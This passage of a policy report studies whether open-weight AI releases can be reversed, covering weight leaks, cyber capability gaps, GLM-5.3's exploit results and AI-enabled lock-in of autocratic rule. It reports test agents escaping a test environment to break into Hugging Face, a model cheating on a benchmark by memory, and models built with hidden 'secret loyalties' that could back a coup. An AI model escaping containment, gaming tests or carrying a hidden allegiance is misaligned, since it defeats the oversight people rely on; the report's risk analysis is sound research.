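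Restoring access didn't undo every effect either. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, think the episode damaged trust in American AI companies abroad and that the damage will be difficult to repair. Bove noted that the government might turn off Anthropic's models again whenever it sees fit. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The stated reason for the June order was security, but a government could use the same power to punish a refusal like that one. So even if recall is a safeguard against proliferation, it also gives a government power over the companies it can force to carry it out.

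A developer can recall a closed model only until its weights leak or are stolen. Meta shared the first LLaMA only with approved researchers, and its weights still leaked. The formula for deletion also applies here, so if 1,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent. Outsiders may also try to steal the weights. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese companies and the Chinese Communist Party were escalating a campaign to steal American AI.

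A theft may spread a model less widely than a release would. A state that steals the weights of a powerful model has reasons to keep them to itself, and the public may never learn of the theft. Pandemic risk might then rise only a little, but the thief could gain a military advantage that would remain even if the original model were switched off.

### Dependence on released models

A release can also become hard to reverse when businesses come to rely on it. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They warned that once such models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to Smalley's (2026) summary in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

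Those figures come from a different technology, network equipment. In their foreword, the chairs recall that another House committee warned in 2012 about equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think the same pattern is emerging in AI, but they write that replacing models derived from a Chinese one "can take months of work".

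The companies they investigated are consistent with the shorter estimate. DoorDash said it would need about six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Replacing those models would disrupt a large business, but would not require physical work such as replacing equipment on mobile phone masts.

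The chairs are more persuasive when they argue that the models are hard to find. An engineer can see a Huawei radio on a tower, but a company might buy software without learning that it contains a renamed Qwen. If Cursor's customers didn't know what Composer 2 was built on, a small hospital is unlikely to know what is inside its appointment system. DoorDash's six months also depend on having capable engineers and an acceptable replacement, and the chairs concede that no American open model yet matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

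Businesses can become just as dependent on closed models. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies which had built Fable 5 into their products might face interruptions after the June order, and that those switching to another model might first need to review their contracts and data rules. A company that has downloaded Kimi or Qwen can keep running the version it has, but its supplier has more power over later versions. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

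## How long a released model stays dangerous

Takedowns and hosting rules barely affect a determined attacker who already has a copy of a model. The harm they can do fades only if the copy becomes less useful. A common argument for open release is that this will happen: although a release can't be undone, newer models and better defences will make the old weights harmless. Hardly anyone still worries about the first LLaMA, for example, although its leak alarmed two senators in 2023.

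The argument has four steps, and each needs something to be true that may not be.

1. The frontier moves on, and newer models overtake the released one. This assumes that nobody can make the old weights much more capable.
2. Defenders get the stronger tools. For this, the best closed models have to be ahead of the best open ones, and their developers have to let defenders use them.
3. Defenders repair the weaknesses that the old model could exploit. They have to find those weaknesses first, and the repair has to reach the people at risk before an attack does.
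4. The old model then adds little to what an attacker could do without it. Either few worthwhile targets remain, or attackers can get something just as good elsewhere.

Some researchers think governments can speed up this process. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that controls on who may develop or use a capability become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses along with bad ones. They recommend also working on adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. A hospital worried about extortion, for example, could take some machines off the internet, patch the software on the others, and keep backups of patient records.

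A new AI capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes cheap and common later. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls this interval an adaptation buffer and argues that society should use it to prepare, because stopping the spread for good would require increasingly intrusive controls. How much society can prepare depends on how long the interval lasts.

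### How far behind the open models are

The open-closed gap is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders can prepare during this time by using or studying the capability before it becomes available without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap for cyberattacks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

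AISI first set the models 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background and little experience of security, while eight called for an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

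The second test was closer to a real break-in. It used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI thinks this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

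AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result mostly reflects what a model can do to a weak target. But AISI didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else.

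The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the cost per task was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker using the weaker V4-Pro could afford about 70 attempts on the network for the price of one with Opus, and so could tolerate many failures.

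AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a similar answer by combining several benchmarks into one score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber skills level with Opus 4.6, a gap of four months, and its overall capabilities level with GPT-5.2, a gap of six. Newer closed models were already well ahead. One of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack, for a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.

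However, CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. The gap therefore reflects what the models can do, which may be more than an ordinary user can get them to do. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to check its safeguards. On the day it came out, GLM-5.2 may have been the best tool available to a criminal without special access to a closed model.

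UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best closed models reached step 28.5.

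Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, which is more worrying than its average. If every run had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, 22 runs would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Someone with the weights can make as many runs as their hardware allows. Failed attempts against a real company might set off alarms, but an attacker can spread them over many companies.

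Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that by October the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind on a combined measure of cyber skill from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general capability since January 2026 at four months. So it isn't clear that the gap in cyber skills is still shrinking, but all of these estimates are under a year.

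How much a shorter gap matters depends on how quickly people make repairs. Suppose, as an invented example, that owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. After 8 months, the middle of AISI's older range, 16 per cent would still be vulnerable when the open model arrived. After 5.5 months, the middle of the newer range, 28 per cent would be. If owners instead took five years to repair half of the systems, the figures would be 91 and 94 per cent, and the shorter gap would hardly matter. Preparation time reduces the harm a release does at the start (h in the loss formula) if people use it, but it doesn't make the remaining harm fade faster.

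### GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed. In July, AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would make the same jumps. A month later, Z.ai announced a model that made much of the same gain.

On 14 August, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available in the meantime to subscribers and through Z.ai's servers. During those two weeks, GLM-5.3 was a closed model, and Z.ai could still have decided not to release the weights.

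Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. It reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

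According to Baptista and Chen, the protections the company described include systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can undo it.

On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Weeks earlier, OpenAI's test agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because the guardrails on American closed models stopped them from helping. The second step of the fading argument assumes that defenders can use the strongest models, but Hugging Face couldn't use them during this emergency.

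The weights were public by early September. On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they accepted that defenders could also benefit. They also described how Anthropic had used its lead to give Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

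Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, but others also found a large improvement. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and that the model completed three of them at least once. That was the firm's best result so far for an open model. Closed models began to reach this level with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a gap of about eight months. The gap looks closer to four months for writing exploits. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

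GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws is harder to judge. Irregular tested it by planting flaws in open-source code, but the model often recognised the code from its training, which contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the firm examined. A model that finds flaws by remembering the original code will do worse on software it has never seen.

The release most weakens the first step of the fading argument, because of how Z.ai made the model. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain comes from post-training. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the number of ExploitGym's 869 tasks solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130. These are Z.ai's own figures, but its ExploitBench figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with the joint British and American results. Z.ai also says the cyber skills developed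 faster than it expected.

A tester who examined GLM-5.2 in June would therefore have measured less than half the score that Z.ai got from the same base model two months later. Z.ai made that improvement with its own training methods and a large collection of practice environments, which it built partly with AI agents. A criminal gang that downloaded GLM-5.2 probably couldn't repeat the work, but a government might, or a well-funded company like the maker of Cursor, which has already built on one of Moonshot's models. The harm from a release can therefore grow for a year or two before it starts to fade, and a test on release day won't measure that growth.

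### Repairing software

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open release of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He says a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

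Delangue's argument works best for software that one organisation updates for everybody, such as a browser or a phone's operating system. Even there, publishing a fix can briefly help attackers. Firefox's developers add security fixes to its public source code before the updated browser reaches users, so anyone can read a fix, work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

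The obvious response is to deliver updates faster, and a well-run software company can probably start doing that within a year or so. Until it does, finding thousands of flaws with a stronger model also creates a risk for defenders, because each flaw needs a fix, and each published fix gives attackers a hint they can use until users install it.

So far, the public record of attacks is little help in judging how serious the problem is. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models, Blanco reports. So many critical flaws were then disclosed, including in GitLab, that people called the month Black October. Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*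 and wrote that the rise in vulnerabilities would take a long time to level off.

The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence of safety, because nobody keeps a central record of what people do with downloaded copies, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. The surge in disclosures is also ambiguous. Owners can repair a flaw once someone has disclosed it, so some of the increase reflects defensive work. Lambert similarly reads reports of strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

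Repair is much slower for equipment that nobody looks after. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, the commentator Gallagher expects cheap open-weight attack tools to do the most damage to industrial control systems and to connected devices such as old security cameras, door controls and heating systems. Owners often don't know exactly what equipment they have, and they seldom update it. Giving defenders a stronger model doesn't help much if the manufacturer has gone out of business or the owner can't stop the machine to install a fix.

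The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argues more broadly that defenders can stay ahead of attackers through digital skill only up to a point, and that AI may be bringing them to that point sooner than anyone expected. If that is right, some systems need protection that doesn't depend on finding every flaw, such as a mechanical valve that releases pressure whatever the control software does. Engineers can install such protections only one plant at a time, and replacing a country's old equipment can take decades.

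Some uses of an old model don't depend on software flaws. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task is the bottleneck for most of the criminal economy, and that a capable agent that criminals can run privately could help them with many tasks at once. For instance, it might sort through stolen files or keep up conversations with victims. Patches don't prevent that kind of help, which gets cheaper as computers improve.

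### Engineered pathogens

The fading argument is hardest to make in biology, the field Amodei's counterexample comes from. A stronger model might help defenders design a vaccine in days, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to hundreds of millions of people. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. That was extraordinarily fast, but millions of people still died during and after that time.

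A software patch also permanently removes a particular weakness from the machines that have it. A vaccine protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, and an attacker can choose another. Defenders need measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching sewage for unfamiliar viruses and cleaning the air in public buildings. All of these exist, but extending them to most of the world would take many years and a lot of public money. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the screening would help people avoid an attack and the cleaner air would help them defend against one.

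There is less evidence about how much current open models would help an attacker in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it did not score whether the answers were correct. Confident but wrong instructions may even waste an attacker's time. The initial harm is therefore very uncertain, but it would probably fade slowly. That makes testing biological capabilities before release more important than testing most cyber capabilities, since a developer that misjudges the biological risk can't count on defenses to catch up.

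### When another release takes over

An old open model can stop adding much risk because defences have improved, or because attackers have moved to a newer open model that is more useful to them. Potential victims are safer only in the first case.

Which of these should count depends on who is deciding. A developer wants to know what difference its own release makes. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, most of the harm after that point would have happened anyway. A government setting a rule for all developers can't discount that harm, because its rule also determines whether the rival publishes.

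Let d be the rate at which defences reduce the harm and s the yearly chance that an equally dangerous open model appears independently. The recovery rate is then d + s for the developer's decision and d for the government's. Suppose, using invented figures, that d is 0.03, s is 2 (an average wait of six months) and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Each unit of yearly harm then adds up to 14.3 units for the government and less than 0.5 for the developer, a thirtyfold difference. Ten developers could each be right that their own release would make little difference, yet together cause the whole harm.

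A developer also has reason to be careful with s. Rivals may have planned to withhold their models too, or may only be able to catch up by building on the developer's published weights. In either case, the replacement wouldn't have come without the developer's release, so that release is responsible for more of the harm than the sum suggests.

### Estimates of λ

No source gives a measured recovery rate for a released model, so the ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above. They cover only improvements in defences, not replacement by other open models. They start when the danger begins to fall, after any increase from further post-training.

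| Where the harm falls | Recovery rate λ per year (judgement) | Time for the harm to halve | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-maintained software, such as browsers and large cloud services | 0.5 to 2 | 4 to 17 months | One organisation can write a repair and send it to everyone |
| Hospitals, small firms and local governments | 0.1 to 0.4 | 2 to 7 years | Repairs exist, but few staff have time to install them |
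| Industrial equipment and connected devices | 0.03 to 0.15 | 5 to 23 years | Owners often have to replace the equipment |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01 to 0.1 | 7 to 69 years | Broad defences need public spending and construction |

The first row could be too high if models like GLM-5.3 keep finding new kinds of flaw in software that defenders have already checked. It could also be too low, because defenders can use AI to write and test fixes as well as find flaws. The range for pathogens is the widest because it depends mostly on politics. A government that had just been through another pandemic might build in five years what would otherwise take fifty.

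In the invented comparison with entrenched control, the ranking changed at a λ of 0.11, and λ is well above that in the first row and below it in the last. Because one release can do harm in several rows at once, an average across them would be misleading. Suppose a release does 10 units of harm a year through well-maintained software, fading at a rate of 1, and 1 unit a year of expected harm from pathogens, fading at 0.03. At a 4 per cent discount rate, the software harm totals 9.6 and the pathogen harm 14.3, even though the software harm starts out ten times larger.

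For software, at least, researchers could replace these judgements with measurements. Once a year, a body such as AISI could take an open model released one or two years earlier and give it the best current post-training and tools. It could then have the model attack common software in a sealed laboratory, testing both the latest versions and the older ones that hospitals and factories still run. The yearly fall in the number of working exploits would be a direct estimate of λ. If the number rose instead, the model would still be getting more dangerous.

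## How hard entrenched political control is to dislodge

Political scientists have dated the beginning and end of nearly every dictatorship since the Second World War, and these dates give a recovery rate, λ, for past dictatorships. Nobody has measured a recovery rate for released models. Past dictators all needed many people to fight, spy and collect taxes for them. A ruler with advanced AI might not, so the historical rate is only a starting point.

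### How long autocracies last

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. An autocratic regime begins when someone takes power undemocratically, or when an elected government stops others from competing fairly. It ends when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when a government with different rules comes to power through force, or when the ruling group changes the rules itself. One regime can therefore outlast several leaders. Iran's monarchy counts as a single regime from 1925 to 1979, although a son succeeded his father as shah.

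The median regime lasted 14 years. If the yearly chance of ending is constant, half of all regimes survive to the median, so e^(−14λ) = ½ and

λ = ln 2 / 14 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent a year. That rate is too high for the comparison with released models, where recovery means that others can again remove those in control by ordinary means. More than half of the breakdowns simply brought in another autocracy. Iranians got rid of the shah in 1979 and did not recover in this sense. An unbroken run of undemocratic years, which Geddes and colleagues call a spell, is a better measure, and they report its median length from two older data sets.

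| What comes to an end | Median length (measured) | λ per year | Chance of ending within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military or personalist regime | 8 years | 0.087 | 82% |
| Any autocratic regime | 14 years | 0.050 | 63% |
| A spell, in a data set that classes each country as a democracy or a dictatorship | 23 years | 0.030 | 45% |
| A spell, in a data set that scores countries on a 21-point scale | 28 years | 0.025 | 39% |

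The last two columns are based on an assumed constant rate. For spells, λ is between 0.025 and 0.03, slightly above the 0.02 in the invented example of entrenched control. So an ordinary autocracy has a little less than an even chance of giving way to democracy before the 20-year deadline.

A constant rate hides large differences between types of regime, though. Monarchies failed at about 2 per cent a year and military regimes at about 13 per cent. In a hypothetical group with equal numbers of each, the average rate would start at 7.5 per cent and fall to about 3 per cent after 20 years, because most of the military regimes would have gone. A regime that has lasted a long time is therefore probably one of the durable ones.

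What follows a regime depends a good deal on how it ends. Fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of those that lost an election or changed the rules themselves. (Geddes and colleagues did not control for other differences between these countries, so the use of force may not be the cause.)

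Personalist regimes, in which one ruler controls policy and appointments with little constraint from a party or the army, are the closest match for a ruler backed by AI. They have usually been short-lived, but force accounted for more than 80 per cent of their collapses, and they were the least likely to give way to democracy. About 69 per cent of their leaders faced exile, prison or death after losing power, so they had little reason to negotiate. If AI made coups and uprisings hopeless, it would remove the threat that has mostly kept such regimes short-lived.

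### How often democracies recover

Many of those spells took place in countries with little experience of democracy. A democracy in decline starts with working courts and elections, so its chances of recovery are better, at least at first. In a policy brief of January 2025, V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries' political institutions, counted 99 episodes since 1900 in which a democracy became significantly less democratic. Democracy broke down completely in about 80 per cent of them, but 46 per cent were what V-Dem calls U-turns, in which democracy broke down and then returned, usually to about its former level and on average within five years of the start of the decline.

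Democratic decline seems to become much harder to reverse the longer it lasts. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has regained its former level after a decline of more than ten years, and V-Dem describes reversal after that point as "close to impossible". If roughly half of the democracies that broke down recovered within a decade, the average recovery rate in that period was ln 2 / 10, or 7 per cent a year, and it then fell to almost nothing.

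Part of this fall comes from the definition. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the method behind these counts, includes a turnaround only if the return towards democracy closely follows the decline and is a reaction to it. The paper gives Pinochet's Chile as an example of a durable dictatorship, yet Chile became a democracy again in 1990, after about 17 years. It is more reasonable to assume that a country that misses the early chance moves to the slower rate of established autocracies, 2.5 to 3 per cent a year.

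The early rate may also be too optimistic. Nord and colleagues found that 70 per cent of all declines in the last 30 years turned around, but their sample includes autocracies that became harsher and then milder again. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out that in 36 of the 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022, the country was not a democracy at the start or the end. They also found that nearly 90 per cent of countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 failed to hold their restored level of democracy for five years. The two exceptions, Mali and Malawi, were no longer democracies by the sixth year.

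Entrenched political control is hard to dislodge partly because a defeated ruler's appointees stay in their jobs. Poland's Law and Justice party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists, and after the party lost power in 2023, the tribunal obstructed the new government's efforts to free the public media from political control.

This five-year test is stricter than this report's standard of recovery, because a country can fall below its restored level and still hold elections that the government might lose. According to the science news service idw, V-Dem's 2026 report counts Brazil and Poland among 18 countries that are becoming more democratic. Still, if many recoveries are partial or brief, the rate of lasting recovery in the first decade must be lower than 7 per cent.

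### Why AI might make a regime last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could lower λ nearly to zero. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

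One argument that AI could make political control harder to dislodge is that it could preserve a founder's views. A founder who leaves a written constitution can't control how later generations will read it, because no text covers every case. An AI system that had spent years discussing the founder's views could keep answering new questions as the founder would have, and it could be preserved without loss. If an institution keeps several copies of a file and restores damaged ones from the majority, the risk of losing the original falls exponentially with the number of copies. If, for illustration, each of five copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, the chance of a majority being corrupted in the same year would be about 1 in 100,000. Keeping the copies on different continents also reduces the risk of losing them all to one fire or earthquake.

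Remembering a goal doesn't ensure that anyone will carry it out, so the second step concerns loyalty. Human officials have other goals too, such as status, safety and a good life for their children. Finnveden and colleagues think people could design AI officials to pursue the institution's goal much more single-mindedly, and could test them in thousands of simulated crises before giving them any power. This depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its designers intend. They argue that a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and because the regime could use slow and expensive methods of inspection if it forbade anyone else to build faster, less carefully built systems.

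The third step is to go through what has brought governments down before.

| Past cause of change | Example | Why it might stop | What this would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | No outside power could win | A world government or one overwhelmingly strong state |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing | AI in positions of authority, or much longer lives |
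| New technology and ideas | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | No invention would help a challenger enough | One dominant coalition, or an end to major inventions |
| Internal revolt | Soldiers stage a coup or refuse to stop one | AI does the work of the army and police | AI that stays loyal |

A dictator's death may do less to end entrenched political control than people expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, since most dictators lose power before they die, but the few who rule until death may matter most.

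People outside the regime could still rebel, so it would also need to watch them. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching one person continuously would cost about $88,000 a year. In past decades, the price of computing fell by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and another such decade would reduce the yearly cost to between $300 and $15,000. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant regime would need to watch everybody so closely.

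If all of this worked, they think a regime could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They argue that such a regime is feasible but say little about how likely it is. Their claim also rests on a demanding condition, which is that the institution has most of the world's economic and military power behind it or reaches uncontested dominance some other way. They consider the steps about memory and outside threats solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal.

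Decisions about releasing a model concern periods far shorter than trillions of years, and over those periods the four causes are worth considering separately. A single country could try to deal with ageing and internal revolt by itself, but only a global power could rule out foreign intervention. The yearly chances from independent causes roughly add up, so removing one leaves the rest. Suppose internal revolt accounted for two thirds of a λ of 0.03, and AI eliminated it. The remaining rate of 0.01 would raise the median spell from 23 years to 69, which is far from permanent but longer than most adults have left to live.

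### Ruling without other people's help

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. If enough of them refuse, the ruler falls. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how advanced AI could end this dependence and so allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize a state.

Singular loyalty means AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them without deciding how they should handle illegal orders. These robots would fire on a crowd if ordered to, which human soldiers have sometimes refused to do.

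AI systems with a secret loyalty appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, and that generation could pass it on to its successors. Years later, an army might buy a model that carries it. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, although Davidson and colleagues describe the deception in those demonstrations as basic and easy to discover.

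Exclusive access means that a few people can use much better AI than anyone else for planning, hacking or designing weapons. The army doesn't need to have robots already, and a group with exclusive access could use it to create the other kinds of loyalty. A company might withhold its most dangerous model from the public for good reasons while its chief executive kept unrestricted use of it.

Each of these makes a takeover more likely, but AI would also change what happens afterwards, and only that change affects λ. A general strike can bring down a government that needs the strikers' work. It has much less effect on a government that can replace them with AI, and a ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped in the coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters than from human ones.

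Davidson and colleagues wrote that all three factors depend on AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, but weaker systems can already help a government control people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems used under different kinds of government and found that centralised personal data, heavy reliance on automation and gaps in oversight, among other features, assist repression under all of them. The systems need not be especially advanced or accurate, because a protester flagged by mistake still gets a visit from the police. AI may therefore lower λ gradually, starting well before any ruler could do without human help, and people could lose influence over the state without a coup.

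### How a short hold on power could lengthen

A ruler can work toward permanent rule in stages, without solving every problem at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill describes leaders who first secure ten years in power, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The means he describes include AI that enforces a constitution, much longer lifespans, and eventually the power to design citizens who approve of the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary.

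A hypothetical calculation shows how much a regime's survival depends on whether its risk of losing power falls over time. Suppose a regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first ten years and the same chance of surviving each later period, with each period twice as long as the one before. Its chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, is 35 per cent. If it instead had a 90 per cent chance of surviving every decade, its chance of lasting even 500 years would be about half of one per cent. If the periods kept doubling and the risk of losing power also halved from each period to the next, the regime would have an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

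The loss formula assumes a constant λ, so it would not capture this at all. A weaker version of the same pattern appears in history, where declining democracies recover fairly often in the first few years but much less often later. MacAskill isn't confident that lasting control will happen, but he thinks events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

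### Reasons to doubt permanent rule

Error correction can perfectly preserve the file that stores an AI official, but the official has to learn new facts to do its job, and nobody can be sure that those facts will never change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could regularly reset its officials to a tested state and start up an untouched copy of the original whenever a difficult question arose. Several copies could consider the question in different ways and vote. If a subject kept causing disagreement, the institution could forbid research into it or, in the extreme case, halt technological progress altogether.

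These methods are plausible, but no one has tried them on anything like a government. The most reliable ones require the state to stop learning, which is safe only if it has no rivals. If its neighbours keep inventing, it becomes easier to defeat every year. The best protection against drift therefore depends on global dominance, which would be the hardest kind of control to achieve.

MacAskill replies that rivals might survive without being a threat. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several AI-backed states could each keep their territory indefinitely. He admits that past periods when defense had the advantage were temporary, because someone eventually found a way past castles and trenches. A reader who commented on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the paper, objected that institutions with conflicting values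 might compete in something like natural selection and keep changing. That would probably keep the world unsettled, but it wouldn't necessarily make it freer.

Rival countries also help the people inside such a state less than they seem to. North Korea's regime has survived for decades beside a far richer and freer neighbour. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they saw happier and wealthier societies abroad. This depended on humans running the state, and AI officials of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe would not lose faith.

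A more promising objection is that rulers would depend on systems they didn't understand. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. "Machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in any human sense, and a regime that frightens its officials into obedience cannot punish a program. AI would also leave many citizens redundant and angry.

This gives a cautious ruler a good reason to avoid automating the army, but it gives the ruler's subjects less reason for hope, because Finnveden and colleagues expect that failed alignment would probably lead to rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics. If the failure is a secret loyalty, the person who planted it takes over. In the terms of the historical data, AI might make individual regimes more fragile but autocratic spells longer. Citizens' anger would also matter less once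 the state no longer needed their work.

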